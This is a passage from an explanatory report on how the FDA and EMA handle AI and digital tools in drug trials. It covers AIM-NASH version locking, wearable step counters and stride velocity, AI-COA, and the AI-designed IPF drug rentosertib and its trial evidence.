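The main difference is that the FDA refers to accelerated approval, where the biopsy result would serve as the surrogate endpoint, though this difference may be small in practice. The EMA also declined to cover using AIM-NASH to decide whether a patient has progressed to cirrhosis, which is one of the final outcomes in longer trials.

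### Which version counts

The EMA's qualification is valid only for AIM-NASH in its current locked state. With its opinion, the agency lists PathAI's user manual for version 1.5, *AIM-NASH Algorithm for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-Alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2023), so it presumably qualified that version. A sponsor planning one trial for both the EU and the US should ask PathAI whether the FDA reviewed the same version.

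PathAI changed even this locked tool several times. It began formal tests with version 1.0.0 and moved to 1.1.0 before the next stage. Its records list three later versions, up to 1.4. PathAI classed all three as low-risk changes, partly on the basis of tests on a small number of slides, and the EMA agreed with that classification.

The EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification. If PathAI retrained the software on a substantial amount of new data, this is what would have to happen before a European application could rely on the new version:

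1. PathAI assesses the change together with all the smaller changes since its last submission, because several minor ones can add up to a major one.
2. Retraining on that scale counts as major, so PathAI validates the software again. It intends to send the results to the EMA before release.
3. The drug company documents every change to the tool in its own marketing application, including the minor ones, and justifies them.
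4. If there have been several major changes, the company discusses them with the EMA before applying, and PathAI may have to seek qualification again.

The third step takes away much of the benefit of qualification. A drug company would have to defend software it did not write, and so would every other company using the new version.

The American position is less clear. Under the general rule in FDA's *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program*, a sponsor may measure a qualified biomarker with a different validated test if the test performs similarly to the original. A sponsor could argue that a retrained AIM-NASH is such a test. But the FDA wrote the rule for biomarkers that exist apart from any one test, such as an enzyme in the blood, and AIM-NASH scores are hard to separate from the software that produces them. The FDA might also ask whether the retrained version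 performs similarly enough to the original. A sponsor would be wise to get the agency's answer before the trial starts.

Device makers can get such changes approved in advance with a PCCP. The EMA noted that other regulators were discussing PCCPs but found no established framework it could apply to AIM-NASH. The FDA's final guidance on PCCPs covers medical devices, and PathAI offers AIM-NASH for research, not diagnosis.

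### The case for locking, and its cost

A trial measures the change between a patient's two biopsies, so the same version of AIM-NASH needs to read both. Suppose 20 percent of patients on placebo and 30 percent of patients on a drug truly improve by one fibrosis stage. Midway through the trial, the sponsor installs a new version that reads one stage too low in 10 percent of the patients who have not improved.

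| | Placebo | Drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same version throughout | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| New version for the second biopsy | 28% | 37% | 9 points |

Both groups seem to do better, and the drug's advantage shrinks slightly. Random assignment limits the effect on the comparison here because the error affects both groups alike. It would not help if the drug altered the tissue in a way that the new version misread. Comparing this drug's 37 percent with a rival's 30 percent from an older trial would also be misleading.

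The sponsor could partly solve the problem by running the new version on the stored images from both biopsies. But it could not redo enrollment, and some patients already in the trial might no longer qualify under the new scores. The sponsor would also need to commit to the rescoring before it knew which patients had received the drug, as under the EMA's rule for pivotal trials.

Locking the tool also has drawbacks. It will continue to have trouble ruling out stage 2 and 3 fibrosis until PathAI retrains it, and laboratories must keep using one model of scanner. The EMA also warned of data drift and advised PathAI to set a performance threshold below which it would retrain the tool. The agency wrote in its opinion that improving the tool was "highly encouraged", but there is no amendment procedure, so each substantial improvement means new validation work and extra paperwork for every drug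 company that uses the tool.

As a reasonable compromise, each trial could finish on the version it started with, while new trials use a newer version that PathAI has compared with the old one on the same slides. This would avoid changing the measurement method partway through a trial, but PathAI would still have to persuade regulators to accept each new version.

### Use in trials

PathAI says the FDA's decision clears the way for sponsors to plan trials around the tool. As an example, it cites the phase 2 WAYFIND trial, whose biopsies it reread afterward. The trial tested semaglutide combined with two other drugs in patients with cirrhosis due to MASH. The combination missed its main goal, an improvement in fibrosis without worsening of the disease, when pathologists scored the biopsies by hand, but met it when they were read with AIM-NASH. PathAI concludes that the trial would have succeeded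 if its design had included the tool.

That claim is too strong, because the reversal does not show which set of scores was right. PathAI sells the tool, and the new analysis came after the original result. Semaglutide alone also appeared to reduce fibrosis in the new WAYFIND reading, but neither pathologists nor AIM-NASH had found that effect in an earlier trial of the drug in patients with cirrhosis.

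The EMA had looked at five earlier rereadings of this kind, in which the software worked without a pathologist. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the benefit was statistically significant only with AIM-NASH. In a trial of semaglutide in patients without cirrhosis, the lower doses looked less effective than in the original reading. Results for resmetirom, which had succeeded with human readers, stayed positive. Because the changes went in both directions, the EMA saw no sign that the tool systematically favors drugs. Five trials that PathAI itself submitted are limited evidence for that conclusion, but they are more informative than WAYFIND alone.

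A sponsor would avoid the main objection to these rereadings by naming AIM-NASH and its version in the protocol before enrolling anyone. Trials may eventually need fewer biopsies. In September 2025 the FDA accepted a letter of intent to qualify a noninvasive measurement of liver stiffness as a trial endpoint, according to ConsultantLive's *FDA Accepts FibroScan Letter of Intent for Surrogate Endpoint in MASH Trials* (2025).

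## Wearable sensors and digital biomarkers as trial measures

AIM-NASH scores tissue samples that a doctor takes at the start of a trial and again months later. A sensor on the wrist or ankle can measure a participant at home, all day, for months. Drug companies like these sensors because a clinic visit records a single day, which may be unusually good or bad. But they then depend on equipment that participants sometimes forget to wear, and on software that another company may update during the trial.

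### From signal to endpoint

A watch measures walking indirectly. Its accelerometer records movement many times a second, and an algorithm identifies which movements are steps. The sponsor then combines the counts into an endpoint, the result on which the trial compares treatments, such as each participant's average daily steps in the last month. Any of these stages can fail while the others work, so the sponsor needs evidence for each one.

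| Stage | What the company has to show | Possible evidence for a step count |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | It measures the physical signal accurately | Bench tests against known movements |
| Algorithm | It computes the intended quantity in these patients | Comparison with steps that an observer counts |
| Endpoint | A change matters to patients or predicts a benefit | Patient interviews, or comparison with an established test |

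The FDA's main guidance on these measures is *Digital Health Technologies for Remote Data Acquisition in Clinical Investigations*, finalized in December 2023, which covers trials of drugs, biological products and devices. The FDA calls evidence that the sensor works "verification" and evidence that the algorithm works "validation". A company can often reuse the manufacturer's test results for both, but validation has to hold for the people in the trial. An algorithm that counts steps well in healthy adults may fail in people with Parkinson's disease who shuffle, even with a perfect accelerometer. Other movements can also cause errors, as in the FDA's example of a bumpy car ride that is recorded as a tremor.

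How much evidence an endpoint needs depends on how new it is. If participants weigh themselves at home instead of at the clinic, the endpoint is still body weight, and the company may not need to justify it again. For a new endpoint, the FDA asks whether it reflects how patients feel, function or survive. If the endpoint is a biomarker used as a surrogate, the FDA instead asks whether it predicts a benefit. For any new endpoint, it also asks whether the drug's effect on the measure is large enough to matter to patients. It suggests, for example, checking whether the new measure can detect the effect of a drug that already works.

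Much of the remaining advice is about collecting data consistently. The company should use the same method in every trial group and define the endpoint in its statistical analysis plan. If participants may use their own devices, the company should show that the permitted brands and models give consistent measurements, and supply a device to anyone without one. It should also consider whether to hide the readings from participants, because people who can see their step count may walk more.

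Missing data are a particular problem with wearables. If participants take a watch off when they feel ill, the missing days will tend to be their worst ones, and their average will look better than it was. The FDA recommends reminders, alerts and a trial period before the study begins, along with a plan for handling the gaps that remain.

### When the software changes during a trial

The FDA's 2025 draft on AI evidence does not explain how to update a model during a trial. The 2023 guidance partly addresses this for sensors. The FDA advises sponsors to expect unplanned changes, such as a security update or a discontinued watch, and to record when and how each device changed. This advice also covers participants' own devices and updates to a phone's operating system.

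After an update, the sponsor should make sure the earlier verification and validation still apply. If the measurements might have changed, it may have to validate them again, using stored data or a new study. If they did change, it should compare data from before and after the update and decide how to adjust the analysis before it learns which participants received the drug. The FDA warns that a significant change in the measurements may invalidate the trial's results, but it does not say how large a change counts as significant.

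Suppose a company is testing a drug for a chronic lung disease against usual care, using a watch to count participants' steps. Participants average 4,000 steps a day at the start, and the drug adds 200 if it works. Halfway through the trial, the watch's maker releases an update that counts 5 percent more steps for the same walking. The table shows average daily steps at the end of the trial.

| Situation | Drug group | Comparison group | Apparent effect | True effect |
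|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, no update | 4,200 | 4,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Drug works, both groups updated | 4,410 | 4,200 | 210 | 200 |
| Drug works, only comparison group updated | 4,200 | 4,200 | 0 | 200 |
| Drug does nothing, only drug group updated | 4,200 | 4,000 | 200 | 0 |

As in the AIM-NASH example, an update that reaches both groups hardly changes the comparison, but an update that reaches only one can distort it. If staff install the update when the drug group comes to the clinic for monthly infusions, while the comparison group stays at home with the old version, a useless drug would appear to add 200 steps. If the clinic instead keeps the drug group on the old version while the other group's watches update overnight, a real benefit would be hidden. Both errors are less likely in a blinded trial, where the two groups follow the same schedule. A trial without a comparison group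 lacks this protection, so the update alone would make a useless drug appear to add 200 steps to the starting value.

An update that raises step counts by 5 percent on average can also affect patients differently. Suppose the old software missed many slow, shuffling steps and the update catches them. The comparison group, still shuffling, gains 7 percent and goes from 4,000 steps to 4,280. The drug group now walks more briskly, so it gains only 3 percent and goes from 4,200 to 4,326. The apparent effect of the drug falls from 200 steps to 46, although both groups received the same update. The smaller figure is more accurate because the old software missed more steps in the comparison group, so freezing that software would have kept the measurement consistent but wrong.

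If the company has kept the raw recordings, it would do better to run both versions on them. Dividing every new count by 1.05 would not fix the problem. The FDA accepts stored output from a device's built-in algorithm, such as a step count, and generally does not plan to ask for raw signals during an inspection. A company could therefore follow the guidance on storing data and still lack the recordings it needs to recalculate its endpoint.

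### Device rules and drug rules

A watch feature sold for detecting an irregular heartbeat is a medical device, and its maker normally needs the FDA's authorization to market it. When a drug company uses the same watch to collect data in a trial, most device requirements, including marketing authorization, do not apply as long as the trial follows the FDA's regulation on investigational devices. The sensor usually poses little risk, so the company does not have to file a separate device application. If the sensor is high-risk, which is uncommon, the company can generally include the device information in its IND.

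The reviewers responsible for the drug then judge whether the sensor is suitable for the trial, consulting the device center if necessary. They may accept a sensor that is not authorized for sale, or reject an authorized one that does not suit the patients or the endpoint. In the FDA's example, a company wants to use an authorized wearable in a trial of an insomnia drug. The authorization may support the company's case if the trial uses the device as authorized, but the company should still consider how well the device distinguishes sleep from wakefulness compared with measurements in a sleep laboratory.

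Some companies find this wasteful. *Patients and Families First*, the Senate HELP Committee's paper on FDA reform, criticizes the agency for making companies revalidate the same tools from study to study, even monitors it has already authorized. The criticism is reasonable if the device, software version and disease are all the same, but weaker if a company moves a step counter from healthy adults to people with Parkinson's disease. The guidance already lets companies reuse existing evidence, so the dispute seems to be partly about whether reviewers follow it.

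A device's PCCP does little to ensure that the device is suitable for a trial. The plan requires each update to meet performance targets, but a trial also needs the device to measure in the same way from start to finish. In the lung-disease example, the old software might have undercounted steps by 5 percent, while the new version might count them correctly. The update would pass any sensible accuracy test in a PCCP, but it could still distort the trial's results.

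The drug company may still be able to learn from the plan, in advance, what kinds of change the maker intends and how it will test them. The drug company could then ask the maker to keep the trial's devices on one version, or at least to give notice of a change and supply results from both versions on the same recordings. A PCCP does not oblige the maker to agree, so the drug company would need to put these terms in its contract.

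### Stride velocity in Duchenne muscular dystrophy

The best-documented decision on a wearable measure comes from Europe and concerns Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that weakens children's muscles until they can no longer walk. Trials have usually measured how far a child can walk in six minutes, but the result depends on the child's motivation and how tired they are from the journey to the clinic.

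The French company Sysnav developed an alternative that uses two watch-like sensors, at least one of them worn at the ankle. Software reconstructs each stride and calculates stride velocity 95th centile, the speed that only the fastest 5 percent of a child's strides exceed. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted this measure as a secondary endpoint in its *Qualification opinion on stride velocity 95th centile as a secondary endpoint* (2019). In July 2023, it accepted the measure as a primary endpoint in its *Qualification Opinion for Stride velocity 95th centile as primary endpoint* (2023). According to *Evidentiary basis of the first regulatory qualification*, this was the first digital measure the EMA had qualified as a primary endpoint.

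The evidence for the sensor and algorithm is good, but the evidence for the endpoint is more limited. Sysnav supplied data from 125 patients and 66 healthy children. Sensors for this measure should record stride length and speed with a typical error below 2.5 percent. The measure also responded to treatment. Eleven patients who started corticosteroids, a standard therapy, were significantly faster after three and six months, though their gains at nine and twelve months were not statistically significant. The FDA suggests this kind of check against a working drug, but this one was very small and had no control group.

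Sysnav had more difficulty showing what a change in speed means for patients. It surveyed 549 patients and caregivers, who considered climbing stairs, avoiding falls and moving without help more important than top speed. The company proposed that a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 meters per second would be meaningful, but the European Medicines Agency found this unjustified. In one small trial, patients whom doctors rated as worse had lost 0.07 meters per second more than stable patients, a difference about the size of the measurement error. The four patients rated as improved had also slowed down.

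The EMA qualified the measure anyway, mainly because it tracks the six-minute walk and is more sensitive to change. The case for its relevance to patients therefore rests largely on the older test. The agency describes the two as highly correlated, which is generous given coefficients of 0.63 to 0.68 between stride velocity and the established tests. At 0.68, patients' ranking on one measure explains less than half of the variation in their ranking on the other. The EMA was more worried that changes in stride velocity over time matched poorly with changes in the older tests. Sysnav attributed this to the older tests being slower to detect decline, and the agency only partly agreed.

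Rabbia et al. (2024), in *Stride Velocity 95th Centile Detects Decline in Ambulatory Function*, describe the measure's first use in a clinical trial, as a secondary endpoint, and report that it detected decline over shorter intervals than the six-minute walk. Greater sensitivity is valuable in a rare disease because it reduces the number of patients a trial needs. That number falls with the square of the ratio of the effect to the background variation, so a measure that makes the ratio 1.4 times as large needs about half as many patients.

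The limits on the qualification reflect these doubts. It covers patients aged four and older who can still walk, in trials meant to show that a drug is better than the alternative. Established tests must also support any stride velocity result used to show that a drug works.

Any wearable may qualify if it measures strides accurately and reliably, whereas the EMA tied its AIM-NASH qualification to one device. Sysnav has already moved from its original ActiMyo sensors to a smaller model with equivalent core sensors, and says it checks every change in its processing software to ensure results differ only by rounding error. That standard is much stricter than allowing a 5 percent shift. For a child whose fastest strides reach 1.5 meters per second, a 5 percent shift would be 0.075 meters per second, more than two-thirds of the average decline Sysnav found over nine months in weakening patients.

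The measure has made little progress in the United States. The FDA accepted a letter of intent for ActiMyo in August 2018, but the project was still at that first stage in March 2026, according to its public FDA record, *DDT COA #000103*. In *Real-world walking speed as a digital biomarker and outcome measure*, Poleur, Tychon and colleagues (2026) found that the FDA had not fully validated any measure of walking speed in daily life. They counted four letters of intent, one of which the agency had declined. Laurent Servais, who co-wrote the review, disclosed in *The long and winding road of digital outcome* that he has worked as a consultant for Sysnav.

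Poleur and colleagues warn that regulators may treat a digital measure as only exploratory if it has not been qualified. That risk is real, but a company can still justify using stride velocity in its own US drug application.

### Apple's atrial fibrillation history

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can come and go, so a short test at a clinic may miss it. Apple's atrial fibrillation history feature uses a watch to estimate a person's burden, which is the share of time their heart spends in this rhythm. On 1 May 2024, the FDA's device center qualified the feature under its Medical Device Development Tools program. It was the first digital health technology to qualify under the program, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2024).

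The FDA allows researchers to use the estimate only as a secondary measure of effectiveness in studies of cardiac ablation devices, which destroy small areas of heart tissue to stop the abnormal rhythm. They may use it before and after the procedure. Apple's application included a study of 280 people that compared the watch with a reference device, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Watch is FDA's first-ever approved digital AFib history device*.

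Such a comparison can show that the watch estimates the burden accurately, but not that lowering the burden prevents strokes. This limitation matters less when the burden is a secondary measure in an ablation study, because the procedure is meant to reduce the abnormal rhythm and the main endpoint must show separately whether it works.

The 2024 decision does not qualify the feature for drug trials. A company testing a heart-rhythm drug could still use the watch and cite Apple's data, but it would have to persuade the drug's reviewers that the measure suits its trial. Someone could seek to qualify the feature for wider use in drug trials through the Biomarker Qualification Program, since the FDA already describes it as a biomarker test.

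### An AI measure of depression and anxiety

AI-COA, a tool from Deliberate AI, estimates the severity of depression and anxiety from recorded interviews. A machine-learning model combines behavioral and physiological signs in the video and sound to produce scores based on the Hamilton scales, which clinicians normally complete after talking to the patient. The FDA (2024) announced in January 2024 that it had accepted AI-COA into ISTAND, but acceptance does not mean that the agency has found the scores accurate.

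Even acceptance took 25 months, from October 2021 to November 2023, according to the company's chief executive in the presentation *Qualification of Depression and Anxiety AI-COA through ISTAND* (Aafjes, 2026). The company is initially seeking qualification for a hybrid endpoint that combines a clinician's rating with the model's. If each rating has a reliability of 0.6, where 1 would mean no random error, their average has a reliability of 0.75, but only if their errors are independent. If a patient hides their distress in the interview, the clinician and the model may both score it too low.

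Aafjes presented pilot results from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on most of a dataset and test it on the rest. He reports that the tool agreed with existing scales and was more reliable than raters at trial sites typically are. However, all the test cases came from the same pilot study, so these results may not hold for other clinics, interviewers or recording equipment.

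Larger studies were still under way in February 2026. One, with 120 adults who have major depression, tests whether a conversational AI can conduct the interview as well as a person. This goes beyond the hybrid endpoint, which still uses a human rater. The study has FDA funding, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Expansion and Evaluation of AI-generated Clinical Assessment*. Another study will check whether scores stay stable when symptoms do and change when symptoms change, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Validate the Temporal Stability and Responsiveness of AI-COA® for Depression and Anxiety*. A drug trial needs both properties because its result depends on the change in each patient's score.

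The FDA had not qualified AI-COA when Aafjes described these studies. If it does, it will have to decide what happens when Deliberate AI retrains the model, as it would with AIM-NASH. Retraining may be a bigger problem for AI-COA, because a new version could respond differently to accents, to cameras or to facial expressions that a drug affects.

### What the FDA asked in 2026

On 31 March 2026, the FDA's drug and biologics centers published a request for information, *Advancing the Use of Digital Health Technologies in Clinical Investigations* (2026). They noted that sensors had advanced considerably since the 2023 guidance. Phones and watches can now test coordination, balance and reaction time, and developers are turning tests for children into games. The centers said they were looking for ways to encourage endpoints based on these technologies.

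The FDA asked what regulatory challenges companies face, how its centers could help, which subjects need guidance and which deserve a public workshop. The questions do not mention software updates, although a company could raise them in answer to any of these. Comments were due within 60 days. Industry groups asked for more flexibility, according to RAPS's *Industry groups seek more flexibility for DHTs in clinical trials*.

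The FDA had separately included a guidance document on its February 2026 agenda about how to engage with the agency on using these technologies in drug trials, which Eglovitch reported was new to the agenda this year. *FDA AI Guidance 2026* (2026), an article by the vendor IntuitionLabs, still described the document as planned in an update on 27 October.

Neither effort appears to have led to a rule. The FDA said it would use the comments to develop guidance and other activities, and the planned document would not bind companies even in its final version. The agenda lists that document as procedural, so it will probably explain whom to contact and when, rather than how much evidence a digital endpoint needs. For now, a company has to ask the division reviewing its drug how large a shift in step counts the FDA would tolerate.

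## Rentosertib and the approval route for AI-designed molecules

Regulators have so far handled AI-designed drugs with their existing procedures because a drug molecule stays the same, even if its maker later replaces the software that designed it. The software in a watch, by contrast, can change halfway through a trial.

Rentosertib is the clearest example of an AI-designed drug. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), the lung-scarring disease that the Fibresolve software helps doctors diagnose. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the drug's biological target and its chemical structure. Rentosertib entered a phase 3 trial in 2026.

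### How the software chose a target and a molecule

Rentosertib blocks TNIK, an enzyme that passes on signals involved in scarring. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's PandaOmics software picked TNIK as the target. The software combined molecular data from patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and with text from papers, trial records and grant applications. It then ranked possible targets by merging scores from several models. To check the method, the company had trained models on data from before a cutoff date and tested whether they predicted the targets that drug companies later took up.

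People restricted the search to kinases, a class of enzymes that many existing drugs block, and filtered for novel targets that a small molecule could reach. TNIK ranked first under those settings. Researchers had already linked it to scarring, and an earlier TNIK inhibitor had blocked a related change in lung cancer cells, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from the lead trial hospital, PUMCH, therefore exaggerates when it claims that AI drove "the whole process".

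A second program, Chemistry42, designed the molecule by running 30 generative models in parallel that shared their structures and scores. The researchers configured it to design molecules that fill the pocket where TNIK binds its energy source, a standard strategy for kinase drugs. The molecules also had to reach into a less common cavity behind that pocket, so that the drug would affect fewer other enzymes.

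Chemists then made and tested the most promising molecules. The first ones bound TNIK strongly but would have made poor drugs. They broke down quickly in liver preparations, interfered with enzymes that clear other medicines, and barely dissolved. Further rounds of design and testing produced the compound now called rentosertib, about 18 months after the search for a target began.

No regulator took part in any of this, and the FDA's 2025 draft on AI evidence does not cover it.

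### From laboratory tests to healthy volunteers

The researchers screened the compound against 430 kinases and measured its effect on the 42 it seemed to inhibit most. It blocked TNIK most strongly. At somewhat higher concentrations, it also blocked several other kinases involved in scarring, so any benefit may not come from TNIK alone.

In mice with chemically scarred lungs, a low dose of rentosertib reduced the scarred area by more than half, and higher doses reduced it by more than three-quarters. The animals' breathing improved about as much as with nintedanib, an approved IPF drug. Such results only weakly predict what happens in patients, and Ren and colleagues note that earlier IPF targets did not lead to effective treatments.

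In the first human study, in Australia, researchers gave healthy volunteers a single dose of 100 micrograms, far too little to treat anyone, to see how the body handled the compound. A phase 1 trial in New Zealand then enrolled 78 healthy volunteers and tested doses of up to 120 mg, and researchers ran another phase 1 trial in China. Side effects were mostly mild, and the drug did not build up in the body over a week of daily doses. Ethics committees approved each trial through their usual process.

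| Step | What the authority considers |
|---|---|
| Choice of target and molecule | Nothing, because the company files nothing |
| First human trials, 2021–2023 | The trial plan, the volunteers' consent and their safety |
| FDA orphan drug designation, February 2023 | Whether the disease is rare and the drug might plausibly treat it |
| FDA clearance of a US phase 2a trial, 2023 | Animal results, manufacturing details and the trial protocol |
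| Chinese breakthrough therapy designation, May 2025 | Early evidence of benefit in patients with a serious disease |
| Phase 3 trial in China, 2026 | Whether the drug slows the loss of lung capacity over a year |

The date of the FDA's clearance comes from a timeline in Insilico Medicine's draft prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing. There is no public sign that any authority raised or lowered its requirements because AI had designed the drug. Orphan status brings financial incentives and a period of market exclusivity, and a drug designed without AI would qualify on the same terms.

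### The phase 2a trial

The first trial in patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, enrolled 71 people with IPF at 22 centers in China. Investigators randomly assigned them to placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received what. About half the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the standard drugs.

The main aim was to test safety. Lung function was a secondary measure, which the investigators tracked through forced vital capacity (how much air a patient can breathe out). Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, gives these figures for the top once-daily dose and placebo:

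| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to 75.6 mL |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 mL | 10.9 to 185.9 mL |

Of the other two groups, each with 18 patients, one took 30 mg once a day and the other took 30 mg twice a day. The second group got the same daily total as the patients who took 60 mg once a day, so the trial compared only two daily amounts of the drug, although the company describes the effect as rising with the dose.

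An increase in lung capacity would be remarkable, since the two standard drugs only slow its decline. Insilico Medicine's *Annual Report 2025* calls the improvement "significant", and the interval for the 60 mg group does lie above zero, but that interval compares patients with their own starting values. The relevant comparison is with placebo, and that difference is about 119 mL. A rough calculation from the two published intervals gives a 95 percent interval for the difference of about −10 to +250 mL, so the results are compatible with either a large benefit or none.

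Lung capacity measurements are also noisy. In two patients, one of them on placebo, they differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment. A single error of that size would shift the average of a 17-person group by about 35 mL. The researchers also reported the results without these two patients.

According to PUMCH, the most common side effects were diarrhea and abnormal liver function, each in 14.8 percent of patients (eight of the 54 who took the drug). PUMCH reports that all side effects went away when patients stopped treatment, and that there were no serious safety issues. *AI Meets IPF*, however, mentions a low rate of serious adverse events. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* also lists low potassium among the rarer problems. Longer trials will need to monitor liver effects, especially in patients who also take one of the two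 standard drugs, because both can affect the liver.

PUMCH also reports a two-point improvement in quality-of-life scores at the highest dose. According to AJMC, however, the investigators called the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive" because results varied widely between groups, though cough improved at that dose. They asked for longer trials in larger and more varied groups of patients from around the world.

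The trial gave Insilico a good reason to run a larger one but did not establish that the drug works. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from October 2026, still treats the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed.

### Where rentosertib stands now

In China, Insilico skipped the usual mid-sized phase 2b trial and went straight to phase 3, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported it would. In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the trial, which is to enroll 320 patients, who will take rentosertib or placebo once a day for 52 weeks. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose.

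The main outcome of the Phase III trial is the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity. McTiernan (2026) notes in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* that the design follows the trial behind nerandomilast, a conventionally discovered IPF drug that the FDA approved in October 2025. Rentosertib will therefore face much the same test as its competitor.

Results are probably more than two years away. The phase 2a trial took nine months to enroll 71 patients at 22 centers. If each of the 47 centers in the new trial recruits at the same rate, enrollment will take about 19 months, and the last patient will finish treatment in the spring of 2029.

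Even a clear success would not guarantee approval in the United States, because all 47 centers are in China. FDA regulations allow approval based on foreign trials alone, but only if the results apply to American patients and medical practice and the agency can rely on the data. The trial's location could therefore cause Insilico more difficulty with the FDA than the drug's AI origin. Insilico's separate US phase 2a trial, planned for 60 patients, was enrolling in mid-2025, and Citeline reported plans for a later US study.

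### Why a change plan has nothing to act on

In 2025, Insilico added new ways to guide molecule design to its Chemistry42 software and rebuilt the module that predicts toxicity, according to its annual report. These changes did not affect rentosertib, which has had the same structure under all three of its names (INS018_055, ISM001-055 and rentosertib). The animal results from before 2024 therefore still apply to the compound that patients are taking in the phase 3 trial.

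Rentosertib is a molecule, and nobody needs Chemistry42 to make, prescribe or take it. Even if Congress extended PCCPs from devices to drugs, Insilico would have no model update to put in a plan for rentosertib. AIM-NASH, by contrast, is itself a model, and a new version can score the same liver slide differently.

If the upgraded software proposed replacing the molecule's fluorine atom with chlorine, the new molecule might bind TNIK better, but it might also stay in the body longer or damage the liver. It would be a different drug and would normally need its own animal tests, IND and trials. The FDA has considered a more flexible approach only for certain families of closely related treatments. Developers can test a retrained model on stored scans, but they can learn how a new molecule affects people only by giving it to people.

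Regulators can require a new application even when the molecule stays the same. Insilico is also developing an inhaled form of rentosertib, which should deliver more of the drug to the lungs. In January 2026, the company applied to China's drug regulator to begin a separate phase 1 trial of it.

The fixed-product argument applies only to the molecule, however, and a company can still use changing models to produce evidence about it. The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* describes an analysis that applied "aging clocks", models that estimate a person's biological age, to blood proteins from the phase 2a trial. The analysis has no bearing on whether rentosertib treats IPF. But if Insilico ever asked the FDA to accept slower aging as a benefit of the drug, reviewers would have to evaluate the clock, and a retrained clock might produce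 a different result from the same blood samples.

### Predicted toxicity in place of animal tests

AI's most important potential use in gathering evidence on a new molecule is in safety testing before the first human trial, where companies have traditionally relied on animals. In 2022, Congress removed the explicit reference to animal tests from the drug law, so a company may now support an IND with other methods, including computer models, if they are good enough.

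In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal tests. The agency plans to start with monoclonal antibodies, a type of protein drug that often acts differently in animals than in people, and aims to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. The alternatives include human cells grown in the laboratory and AI models that predict toxicity. The FDA published draft guidance on such methods in March 2026. Neither document is binding, so a company that wants to drop an animal study needs to ask the FDA's reviewers whether they will accept the substitute.

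A model that is useful for choosing molecules may be inadequate for this purpose. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate molecules would damage the liver. A toxicity model trained on known drugs identifies 8 of the 10 and correctly clears 81 of the 90 harmless ones, but if the molecules have unfamiliar structures, it identifies only 5 of the 10.

| | Familiar structures | Unfamiliar structures |
|---|---|---|
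| Harmful molecules caught | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless molecules cleared | 81 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Harmful molecules among all those cleared | 2 of 83 (2.4%) | 5 of 86 (5.8%) |

A model's prediction can help a company decide which molecule to make next, because later tests should catch its mistakes. If the prediction replaces one of those tests, a mistake could affect a trial volunteer, so under the FDA's 2025 draft guidance the company would have to show that the model works for similar molecules.

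AI design can make this harder to show. Design software often uses a toxicity model to discard bad candidates, so the remaining molecules have already scored well on it. Submitting the same score as evidence of safety would add almost nothing. It could also mislead, because a program that searches huge numbers of structures for good scores will tend to find molecules that the model wrongly rates as safe. A convincing test would use a separate model or laboratory method that had been checked on molecules from a similar design process.

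None of this creates a special route for AI-designed drugs. A company can submit toxicity predictions for a molecule its chemists designed by hand, and Insilico still tested its AI-designed molecule in mice and rats.

### Modeled first doses

Models can also help choose the first human dose. The traditional method starts with the highest dose that caused no harm in animals. If that dose is 50 mg per kilogram in rats, the company divides it by 6.2 to adjust for body size, giving about 8 mg per kilogram, or 480 mg for a person weighing 60 kg. It then divides by a safety factor of at least ten, so the first dose is no more than about 48 mg.

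A model can instead simulate how the human body will absorb and clear the drug, and estimate the dose at which its concentration in the blood would become dangerous. In June 2026 the FDA published a draft on using models to choose first doses. Many of these models are based on known physiology and use no machine learning. When AI makes the prediction, the risk rating in the 2025 draft can help assess it. The consequence of an error is high because a wrong first dose could badly injure a volunteer. The model's influence depends on what other safeguards protect the volunteers.

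Researchers began testing rentosertib with a 100-microgram dose in Australia, then raised single doses in steps from 10 to 120 mg in New Zealand. After each step, they could compare the measured drug levels with the predicted ones. In a trial like this, the prediction matters most for the first few volunteers, because measurements soon replace it.

### Zasocitinib and what counts as AI-designed

No AI-designed drug appears to have won FDA approval by early December 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. The FDA accepted Takeda's application under priority review, with phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The agency's decision is due in mid-March 2027, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reported.

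In a trial against deucravacitinib, an existing pill that blocks the same enzyme, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, attributes the gap to how selectively zasocitinib blocks the enzyme and how long its effect lasts. Reviewers can assess both of these properties without knowing how the molecule was found.

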